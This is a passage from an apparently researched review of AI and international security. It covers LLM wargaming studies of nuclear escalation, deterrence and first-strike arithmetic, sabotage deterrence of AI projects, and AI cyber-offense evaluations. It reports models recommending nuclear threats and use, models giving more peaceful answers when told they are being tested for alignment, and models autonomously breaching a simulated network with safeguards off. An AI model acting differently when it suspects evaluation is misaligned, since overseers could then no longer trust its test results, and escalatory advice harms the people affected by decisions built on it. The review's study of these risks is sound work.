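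The most widely reported finding was that 95 per cent of games involved tactical nuclear use. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same percentage for a much milder outcome, nuclear signalling by both sides. The figure for tactical use counts every action at 450 or above, including the threats at 850 and 950. It is also the share of games with at least one such action, so it doesn't support AI Frontiers' statement that models reached for the nuclear trigger 95 per cent of the time.

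The share of games with at least one choice at 450 or above can be much higher than the share of decisions at that level. An average game lasted almost 16 turns, or about 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision had an independent 9 per cent chance of being at 450 or above, about 95 per cent of games would contain at least one. This fits the critique's reading of Payne's charts, in which no model chose such options in more than 11 per cent of its actions. For a real crisis, though, the share of games may be more useful, since a single nuclear strike would be a catastrophe.

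No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of actions. Nuclear escalation rarely made an opponent back down. After one side went to 450 or above, the other lowered its own level in 14 or 18 per cent of cases, depending on which of the paper's counts one uses.

The rules explain part of this. A side that made a concession while its opponent pressed forward lost territory automatically. Threats against cities also gained little territory until one side had used a tactical nuclear weapon, so the scoring rewarded tactical use. Some briefings also encouraged nuclear use. One told the models that the nuclear taboo "exists for good reason" but that, facing national annihilation, they had to consider every option. A model that then used a nuclear weapon may have been following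 its instructions. The effect of deadlines is also hard to isolate, because the briefings for games with deadlines described different scenarios from those for games without them.

Still, the rules did not force the models to escalate. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond the announcement at 125. Claude and Gemini played the same scenario and reached 850 within 16 turns. The models did behave differently, even if the game exaggerated how aggressive they were.

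### Many threats and little use in the benchmark

Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, asked eight models to recommend a course of action in scenarios with no territory at stake and no winner. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. In those 76, the models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers varied which real country was making the decision and asked every question five times, with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 answers.

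Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of these answers depending on the model. This pattern fits the taboo, which forbids use, but Jensen and colleagues worry that software which suggests nuclear threats so readily could help normalise them.

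Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so newer models can't be the only reason their results differ. The results also differ partly because one study counted single answers and the other counted whole games. If each of 31 decisions had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use would be about 47 per cent. Decisions in a crisis are not independent, and the benchmark did not test sequences of them. Even so, a low rate per answer does not show that a model would be safe through a long crisis.

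The answers also varied between runs. They were the same in all five runs on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on these questions, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

The models' recommendations depended heavily on which country was making the decision. When it was North Korea, they recommended nuclear threats or use in 31 per cent of answers, compared with 10 per cent for the United States in the same situations. This may be bias, or it may reflect real differences in doctrine. In a small sample that the researchers reviewed by hand, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its no-first-use policy.

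Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model, but it declined to cooperate 69 per cent of the time in the arms-control scenarios. The question format may have contributed. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of arms-control questions, models chose it 14 times out of 24 and proposed conditional cooperation each time. A planner who gives a model only two options may therefore mistake willingness to cooperate under certain conditions for refusal.

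### The same model in a board game

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in a third test. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country facing an opponent without nuclear weapons. A launch always won the game, and the opponent could not retaliate. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in every scenario and language, and three other models did so in at least 83 per cent.

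In principle, this is the clearest test of the taboo, because fear of retaliation plays no part. But the prompt described the decision as a move in an academic game, said the model's leaders expected it to win, and never mentioned civilians. The model's choice may therefore not show whether it shares the taboo, since people destroy cities in board games without breaking any norm. When Touchent asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, several models refused to answer.

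Claude's results are more informative because they varied. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Touchent then kept the prompt in English but told the model which language to reason in. It launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and in 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese.

In Japanese, Claude often wrote about moral costs and lost lives, which the prompt had not mentioned. In English, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs whose reasoning contained moral words and in 11 of the 17 whose reasoning did not. This suggests that Claude had learned something like the nuclear taboo, and that the wording of a prompt could determine whether the taboo affected its decision. It does not prove that moral reasoning caused the restraint, because Touchent chose the list of moral words after reading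 the answers, and a model produces its reasons and its decision together.

### When the prompt mentions a test

Models can also change their answers when they have reason to think they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be, from 0 to 100, to start a full-scale war. The questions did not mention nuclear weapons. They varied five features, including the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, each either low or high, which made 32 scenarios. Each model judged every scenario ten times with an opening sentence telling it that it was being tested for alignment with human values, and ten times without that sentence. The prompts were otherwise identical.

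That sentence cut the average score from 21 to 7, and all 20 models became less willing to start a war. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 27 to almost zero. The models' apparent priorities also changed. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest influence on 17 models, but adding it made civilian victims the largest influence on 12.

The new ranking was less humane than it looks. It changed mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. They also gave less weight to military deaths and economic costs, and there was no clear evidence that they gave more weight to civilians overall. Chupilkin tested one unusually blunt sentence, and a subtler hint might have a smaller effect.

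A model may therefore seem more peaceful than it would be in use if the test looks like a safety test, and more warlike if it looks like a game. A staff officer's request for options doesn't closely resemble either, so it is hard to say whether existing tests are more likely to overstate or understate how warlike a model would be in use.

Models are also sensitive to wording on non-nuclear questions. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) had eight models play out American pressure on Denmark over Greenland. All eight became more aggressive when the prompt stressed that the United States might use coercion. Prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future brought escalation back close to its usual level.

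### The missing human comparison

Researchers would need to know how people behave in a nuclear crisis before they could say that models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons. There have been very few such crises, and none led to a nuclear war between two nuclear powers. Payne points out that the taboo may look stronger than it is because every such crisis has ended without nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to their scenarios, though they recommend collecting some from experts.

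Comparing models with people in other kinds of crisis helps only partly. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same four exercises that groups of American students had played, on subjects including Taiwan and the Arctic. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round, and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. The students were not national leaders, and agreeing with them does not prove good judgement. But the fall in agreement suggests that a model that acts like people at the start of a crisis may not do so for long.

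All six models chose more severe actions in the second round, but their explanations were mostly about cooperation, stability and reducing risk. The tone of an explanation may therefore be a poor guide to how forceful the recommended action is.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that wargames are meant to study people, and that games between models provide evidence only about models. It suggests that models escalate because of the texts they were trained on. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on being believed. Private doubts seldom reach the training data. Panda and Reddie therefore encourage strategists to write more about how to end wars and how to accept defeat when the alternative is nuclear war.

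This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing the training data and rerunning the games. Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* quotes Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on both of the 2024 studies, as saying, "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation." She added that researchers don't really know why.

### Using models in planning

The best-supported finding is that the framing of a question changes a model's advice, since it appears in wargames, multiple-choice questions and ratings. Models also often differ from one another, but their ranking depends on the task. Claude Sonnet 4 threatened cities more often than the other two models in Payne's games, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was among the least forceful in the benchmark's crises. Models escalated over several rounds in Rivera's, Payne's and Solopova's exercises. The finding that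 models never make concessions has much less support, because it comes from 21 games whose scoring punished concessions. Companies have released newer models since Payne's tournament, and nobody knows whether they would play the same way.

These results matter most for staff who ask a model to draft or rank options. The model might recommend a nuclear threat to one officer but not to a colleague who asked the same question. Staff could check how much of the advice was chance by asking many times, shuffling the options and rewording the question. They could also ask for the best available concession, in case the model does not suggest one.

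Using a model to play the enemy carries a different risk. A planner who asked a model how North Korea would respond might treat the model's frequent nuclear threats as intelligence, when they could just reflect what people have written about the country. If the planner's government then put its forces on alert, North Korea might mistake this for preparation for an attack and put its own forces on alert.

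Panda and Reddie see more promise in using models to support games that people play. A model can write scenarios, suggest enemy moves the players have overlooked, and search hundreds of pages of notes for patterns. Its advice may still be biased towards escalation, but the players can challenge it before anyone acts on it.

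## Nuclear deterrence and the fear of falling behind

A government has a strong reason not to attack a nuclear-armed rival that could still retaliate after being struck, however aggressive its human or machine advisers are. This second-strike capability protects even weak countries. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic power but have had little success in making it act against its will.

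James Fearon makes a similar point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers published by RAND. Before nuclear weapons, wars between major powers were like wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. Fearon compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. On this view, AI could make a country much richer and its army much better without making it safe to invade a nuclear-armed rival. To invade safely, the country would need to destroy the rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or stop almost all of them from reaching their targets.

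### What an attacker would have to do

Countries protect their nuclear weapons in different ways. The United States keeps them in underground silos, on submarines and on bombers. Britain keeps them only on submarines, while Russia and China also drive missiles around on large trucks. An attacker could try to destroy the weapons, cut them off from the people who give the orders, or intercept the missiles in flight.

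Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for them, but the oceans are noisy and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar. The radar may be able to detect the slight wake a submarine leaves on the surface. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes a system that would add satellites with lasers, which could detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones to follow any submarines the satellites found. Winter-Levy doubts that such a system could find every submarine at once. It would need an enormous number of drones, and the other side could jam the sensors, sabotage them, or confuse them with recordings of submarines.

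AI seems better suited to finding mobile launchers. Satellites and other sensors already collect more data than analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training a model to recognise them. An attacker would not need each launcher's exact location, because it could bombard the surrounding area with nuclear warheads, and it would need fewer of them if AI narrowed that area. But the defender can hide launchers in tunnels or under netting, move them at night, and build decoys.

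An attack on the command system would have to reach much better protected targets. The American system has more than 150 parts, and some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground. A cyberattack might delay orders long enough to help the rest of an attack succeed, but the attacker could not test it on the real network without revealing it. Shaw, Williams and colleagues interviewed 32 experts for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (2025). They also worry that AI could use commercial data to identify the people who run nuclear forces, then send each of them tailored deceptions or threats on their personal phones.

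Even a government that has lost its leaders may retaliate. British submarines carry a sealed letter that may tell the commander to launch if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a semi-automatic system that could enable a launch without further action by its leaders. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the nuclear strategist Austin Long explains that Soviet leaders had no clear line of succession and did not trust their officers enough to delegate the decision. He suggests that a leader with the same problem today might want an AI that imitates the leader's own judgement.

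Missile defence is difficult because a defender has less than 30 minutes to track and hit possibly hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound. AI could help to tell warheads from decoys, but decoys are much cheaper than interceptors. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on defences that might stop North Korea's arsenal but not Russia's. A rival could also attack without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, and a desperate state might try to smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities in advance.

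### The arithmetic of a first strike

Suppose a country has 100 launchers, and an attack destroys each one with probability p, independently of the others. On average, 100 × (1 − p) launchers survive. The chance that the attack destroys all of them is p¹⁰⁰, so the chance that at least one survives is 1 − p¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that at least one survives |
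|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | More than 99.99% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 10% |

An attacker that can destroy each of 100 launchers with 99 per cent certainty still has a 63 per cent chance of facing retaliation. Some launchers matter far more than others, since a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

Strategists disagree about how much a country would gain from being able to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons. Most academics who study deterrence think it would gain little, because even ten surviving missiles could cause a catastrophe. American policymakers have long assumed that limiting the damage is worthwhile, since losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If the second view is right, AI could make a country's threats more credible in a crisis well before it enabled that country to disarm a rival completely.

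The calculation changes if the launchers tend to survive or be destroyed together. Suppose the attacker relies on one AI system to find all 100, with a 99 per cent chance that it locates every launcher and a 1 per cent chance that decoys cause it to miss them all. On average one launcher still survives, but the chance that any survive falls from 63 per cent to 1 per cent. The attacker is much more likely to destroy every launcher, but if the attack fails, all 100 survive.

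Defenders can create the same kind of risk for themselves. If every launcher depends on one communications network, a single hack might disable them all. Keeping some weapons in silos, some at sea and some on aircraft makes it less likely that one breakthrough will defeat the whole arsenal.

An attacker also has to trust its own estimates, and nobody can rehearse the destruction of another country's nuclear forces. Suppose a leader's staff say that each of 100 enemy launchers has a 99 per cent chance of being destroyed, but the leader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the staff are wrong and half the launchers would survive. The expected number of survivors then rises from one to about six. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who spoke to 80,000 Hours alongside Winter-Levy, doubts that a president would accept without question an AI system's claim to have found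 all of China's nuclear weapons.

### Countermeasures and their dangers

Defenders can often cheaply improve the chance that some of their launchers survive. Suppose a country with 100 launchers adds 300 decoys that look exactly like them, and the attacker has enough weapons to hit 200 targets. On average, the attack will hit only half of the real launchers, so 50 will survive even if every weapon works. Building more launchers also helps. If each has a 99 per cent chance of being destroyed, increasing their number from 100 to 200 raises the chance that at least one survives from 63 to 87 per cent. Neither measure requires AI as good as the attacker's. Fearon cites a suggestion that, if the oceans did become transparent, the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

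But these measures can make war more likely in other ways. A rival may not be able to tell whether new missiles are for retaliation or a first strike, so it may build more of its own, as in any security dilemma. Launchers that drive faster are harder to hit but more likely to crash. A government that fears losing contact with its forces may let lower-ranking officers decide when to launch, which increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war by mistake.

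Launch on warning is especially dangerous. Under this policy, a country fires its missiles when its sensors indicate an attack, before the first warhead lands. This protects the missiles from a first strike, but a false alarm could start a war, and leaders would have very little time to check the warning. Pimpale notes that a missile fired from a submarine on a low path could travel 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes.

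AI could push countries towards this policy by making them fear for their hidden weapons. At a Federation of American Scientists meeting of experts, one participant pointed out that delay is often useful in a crisis because it gives diplomats time to talk. Shaw and colleagues say AI might also make warnings more reliable by combining data from many sensors. This would make false alarms less likely, but leaders might then trust the system more when it was wrong.

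### Gradual and abrupt progress

How well countermeasures work depends partly on how much time defenders have to adopt them. In a February 2026 paper from OpenAI, Pruet and colleagues examine three ways AI could affect relations between states. AI could change states' ability to use force and deter attacks, the resources that make them powerful, and their ability to understand what their rivals are doing, including how long secrets stay secret.

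Their main example of the first pathway is submarine detection. If AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster by 2030, then by 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate. The US Navy is planning twelve new Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one is first deployed, detection science would be fifty years ahead of where planners would have expected it to be when that submarine retires.

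Superconductors that work at higher temperatures could make this happen by making very sensitive magnetic detectors more practical at sea. AI had shown some promise in the search for such materials when Pruet and colleagues wrote, but nobody had confirmed a breakthrough. A tenfold acceleration is also an assumption, not a forecast. AI has already made important discoveries in mathematics, but a new sensor needs experiments, and a navy then has to build and deploy it. These steps would give other countries some time to respond.

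The paper contrasts two ways AI might improve. In the gradual case, AI improves steadily as computing power grows, and a country that falls behind loses some influence but can adapt. In the abrupt case, AI crosses a threshold and quickly gives the leading country a decisive advantage. In a third, intermediate case, AI becomes extraordinarily good at a few things, such as finding software flaws, but remains ordinary at others.

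Military planning is one area where AI might improve abruptly. Some plans look good at first and fail only many moves later, like a trap in chess. Suppose a planner can recognise a trap only by looking ten moves ahead. An AI that improves from looking six moves ahead to eight still can't recognise it, but one that improves from eight to ten can avoid it and set it for a rival that looks only eight moves ahead.

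### When a preventive attack would pay

According to Pruet and colleagues, a country that is behind has little reason to attack if AI's benefits arrive gradually, but more reason if they arrive abruptly. To see why, suppose a government believes that if it does nothing, its rival's AI will cause it a loss L with probability q. Its expected loss from waiting is then q × L.

The government could instead attack the rival's AI project. The attack costs c, including any retaliation, and succeeds with probability s. If it fails, the government still faces the original danger, so attacking costs c + (1 − s) × q × L on average. This is less than the cost of waiting only if

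s × q × L > c.

Suppose the attack has an even chance of success (s = 0.5), the loss would be total (L = 100), and the attack costs 20. Attacking is then worthwhile only if q, the chance of the loss, is greater than 20 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 0.4. A government that put this chance at 30 per cent would wait, and one that put it at 50 per cent would attack. But if AI improves gradually and the loss would be only 30, s × L is 15, and the attack isn't worth its cost even if the loss is certain.

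Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, describes three ways to discourage such attacks. Protecting data centres or keeping backups elsewhere reduces s, the chance of success. If s falls to 0.25, an attack is worthwhile only if q exceeds 0.8. A credible threat of retaliation raises c, and if c reaches 60 in the original example, an attack is not worthwhile at any value of q. Reassurance, such as sharing the technology, can reduce both q and L.

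Retaliation is a weak threat when the victim might not know who attacked it. A missile strike on a data centre would be easy to trace, but sabotage by a hacker or a bribed employee might not be. Countries that already distrust each other may also doubt each other's reassurances.

The formula leaves out some reasons to wait. An attack might only delay the rival's project, and the rival might then work faster and in greater secrecy. Mueller adds that China might be content to let American companies make the expensive discoveries and then put them to better use. In that case, it would rather spy on American laboratories than destroy them. But a government that expects its rival's data centres to be much better protected next year has a reason to attack sooner.

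*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a broad range of tasks at least as well as people, would be less stable than the Cold War. It starts with a model of a nuclear first strike that costs I, succeeds with probability π, and brings a prize V if it succeeds or destruction D if it fails. A country that waits keeps what it has, so a strike is worthwhile only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π. If I is 10, D is 1,000 and π is 0.5, V must exceed 1,020. If the other side protects its weapons so well that π falls to 0.1, V must exceed 9,100.

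In the paper's model of the AI race, waiting is dangerous because the leader will dominate everyone else if it builds AGI and controls it, and everyone will suffer if it loses control. The claim that the leader would dominate assumes that nuclear weapons would no longer protect the loser, which Fearon thinks is unlikely. If Fearon is right, L, the loss from falling behind, is much smaller than a frightened government might think, and the case for attacking is much weaker.

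But leaders act on what they believe, so they could attack to prevent a danger that does not exist. Sarah Kreps argues in the same RAND collection that the most dangerous period is the one before anyone knows what AGI can do, and that faster and more open development could shorten it. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is itself the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Openness also helps only if the truth is reassuring, because rivals who learned that a decisive breakthrough was close would raise their estimates of q.

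### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think states could turn this temptation to attack into a source of stability. They are mainly concerned with superintelligence, or AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If one state built and controlled it, other states might be at that state's mercy. They would also be in danger if that state lost control of the AI. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop any such project before it succeeds, and the knowledge that they might do so could discourage a state from starting one.

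Hendrycks and colleagues use the term Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, for an arrangement in which rival states deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Rivals could begin by secretly interfering with a model's training, move on to cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that AI projects are easy to sabotage because they need large, hot buildings that are hard to put underground, their supply chains are fragile, and security at most laboratories is lax. To limit the risk of war, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

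Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM, a state threatens to sabotage a project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of sabotage therefore works even if nobody can tell who carried it out.

The plan depends on rivals noticing a dangerous project in time, which is the objection raised in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that rivals must be able to detect some level of progress and stop it before it leads to AI smarter than people. A satellite photograph of a data centre does not show whether the computers inside are training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. A government with poor information might miss a dangerous project or bomb a harmless one.

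States would also need some idea of where the threshold lies. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest "intelligence recursion", in which AI designs the next generation of AI without human help. David Abecassis objects that this stage might last only days or weeks, too short a time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. They add that a threshold can be useful without being exact, since the United States has never specified how bad a cyberattack would have to be to prompt a nuclear response. But everyone would notice if a cyberattack took down the American power grid, whereas companies are handing research over to AI gradually and mostly in private.

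Another objection is that sabotage may not do enough harm to deter anyone. A state that refuses to give up its project risks losing only what it would have given up anyway, so it might as well try. Suppose that success would be worth 100, and that a state whose project is sabotaged loses the 10 it has spent. At an 80 per cent chance of sabotage, the expected gain from continuing is still 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 10 = 12. The state would do better to stop only if the chance of sabotage were above about 91 per cent. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and that its refusal to negotiate would justify stronger measures. Their answer gives more reason to think that sabotage would slow a race than that the threat of sabotage would prevent one.

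The most serious objection is that sabotage could lead to war. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) suggests that the reaction to an attack on AI infrastructure will depend on how much the victim's armed forces rely on it. Data centres that help to run an army would be military targets, and their loss might look like the first stage of an invasion. Some evidence suggests that attacks on important military assets need not lead to nuclear war. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked five Russian airbases with drones and reportedly hit nuclear-capable bombers, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Russia and Ukraine were already at war, so the case is weak evidence of how China or the United States would react in peacetime.

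Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They compare sabotage of AI projects to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is not very reassuring, because the United States was at war with Iran five months later, although the war may have had other causes.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that both a race and a regime of mutual sabotage risk escalation, but argues that sabotage has the advantage of slowing progress, which leaves more time to make AI safe. It also predicts that the regime would be temporary, because better chips and more efficient training will let states build powerful AI with less hardware, which will be easier to hide. Agreed inspections would therefore be worth having whether or not threats of sabotage work, and states would have to set them up while data centres are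 still large enough to find.

### Whether a lead would last

A lead in AI is less frightening if rivals can soon catch up, but a lack of compute is one thing that could stop them. Pruet and colleagues ask whether a country with ten times as much compute as its rival could make scientific discoveries decisively faster. If the most important abilities require far more compute than anyone has used so far, only the United States and perhaps China will be able to develop them. If they require little compute, small groups might be able to develop dangerous weapons.

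Counting chips would not show which country is ahead. Pruet and colleagues roughly estimate that the United States has more than five million AI chips, but companies own most of them and use them for ordinary business. The researchers therefore propose measuring how much work of a given quality a country's models can produce each day, and how long the government would need to redirect the country's computers to a national purpose in an emergency. A country with less compute could have an advantage in a crisis if its army could put that compute to use sooner.

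Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, since states that controlled uranium could limit the spread of nuclear weapons. But the nuclear policy scholar Ankit Panda, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, thinks the comparison has serious limits. Nuclear inspectors know roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb requires. Nobody can say how many chips a dangerous AI requires, because data and training methods also matter.

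A lead in models seems easier to lose than a lead in compute. Chinese companies offer capable models that anyone can download and run. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) reports that American firms, including Airbnb and DoorDash, are adopting such models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney question whether the United States or China could get a decisive advantage, and think the two countries are probably only months apart.

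A gap of a few months could still matter if progress became fast enough. Suppose two countries are six months apart, and some measure of AI's ability doubles every year. The leader is about 1.4 times as capable. If the measure doubles every two months instead, the same lead makes it eight times as capable. Wildeford and Delaney's point is therefore strongest if progress does not speed up sharply, but people who fear intelligence recursion expect that it will.

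One way to catch up is distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

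Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, whereas two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. All of these sources were anonymous, and nobody has published a measurement that would settle how much distillation has helped.

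If distillation is as important as Washington thinks, China's progress depends partly on access to American models, and American companies could widen the gap by keeping their best models private. China would then be less certain how far behind it was, which could make it more afraid of a decisive breakthrough. Distillation also does not provide the chips needed to run a model. A country that copies a rival's best model but has a tenth of the rival's compute can run only about a tenth as many copies, which could matter a great deal if the copies do research or control drones.

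### Whether deterrence will survive

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to survive because the attacker has to succeed everywhere at once, while the defender needs only to create doubt. They also point out that technical superiority does not guarantee political control. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not use its weapons to disarm the Soviet Union, and it later lost wars to much weaker opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

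Pimpale thinks a large lead in AI could overcome the attacker's disadvantages by making weapons much cheaper. The argument depends on how much it costs to neutralise each new weapon. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, a country that relies on missile defence will go broke, but if AI cut the cost of the interceptor to $100,000, its rival would go broke instead. Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware perhaps ten times cheaper to develop and produce by the mid-2030s.

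In this example, though, a tenfold reduction would only bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Reaching $100,000 would take a hundredfold reduction. The evidence for even a tenfold reduction is weak. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 31 to 51 per cent of their money on production and most of the rest on research and administration. If AI did all the research and administration for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require production costs to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths. Some of that may be possible, since design and testing make many components expensive. But a rival could build cheap decoys in the meantime.

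Pimpale also argues that more accurate missiles with smaller warheads could disarm a country while killing tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would make leaders less reluctant to use them. This could well weaken the nuclear taboo, although such an attack might still use hundreds of nuclear weapons.

Much of the disagreement is about speed. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that there could be dangerous periods if AI improved faster than other countries could adapt. Something like this happened in the Cold War, when the US Navy was surprisingly good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, though never good enough to attempt a disarming strike. Thousands of new satellites or interceptors would be easy to see, and rivals would have years to respond. But a sudden improvement in the software that analyses existing intelligence could stay secret, so its owner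 might gain an advantage before rivals knew to respond.

Present evidence favors the view that deterrence will survive, at least while AI progress leaves countries time to respond. But both sides expect that, long before anyone could carry out a disarming strike, fear of an AI breakthrough will lead countries to build more weapons and give themselves less time to decide. Winter-Levy and Lalwani recommend that governments check their command systems for flaws that AI could exploit, keep talking to their rivals, and be careful about publicly describing AI as a race for a wonder weapon.

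A treaty could go further by limiting satellites, interceptors or the compute used for military research. Pimpale doubts that the leading country would sign one, arguing that only the country that is behind would benefit. But the leader would also benefit if the treaty made its rival less likely to sabotage its data centres or launch missiles on a false alarm.

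## Cyber attack, secrecy and the control of dangerous knowledge

A cyberattack takes little more than computers and skilled people, unlike a disarming nuclear strike. AI can supply the skill cheaply, so it may change cyber conflict well before it puts any country's missiles at risk.

The shortage of skilled attackers has protected many organisations that were not worth the effort of attacking. Suppose a break-in attempt takes $20,000 of expert labour and succeeds one time in ten. Each success then costs an average of $200,000, so an attacker has no financial reason to attack a target worth less than that. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to $200 and the success rate stays the same, any target worth more than $2,000 becomes profitable to attack, including most dental practices. A spy agency that doesn't care about profit could make a hundred times as many attempts for the same money, and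 people who lacked the skill to carry out attacks could begin to do so.

### The Zero Energy test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured this skill in the strongest models. Its experts spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company computer network, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. They did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models had compromised the network without human help in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did so.

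Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. As recently as April, the record was still Claude Mythos Preview's success against a small, weakly defended network.

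Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.
- Automated protection software was running, but no person or AI was responding to intrusions.
- A setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login details.
- The network lacked the latest security updates, and one of Windows' built-in protections was off.

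The missing safeguards matter least for judging the long-term danger, since a thief who stole a model could remove them. The missing defenders matter more, because a security team would have many chances to notice a 15-hour attack. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

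A perfect score also depends on how hard the test is. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports results on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the challenges rated hard, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the top category.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

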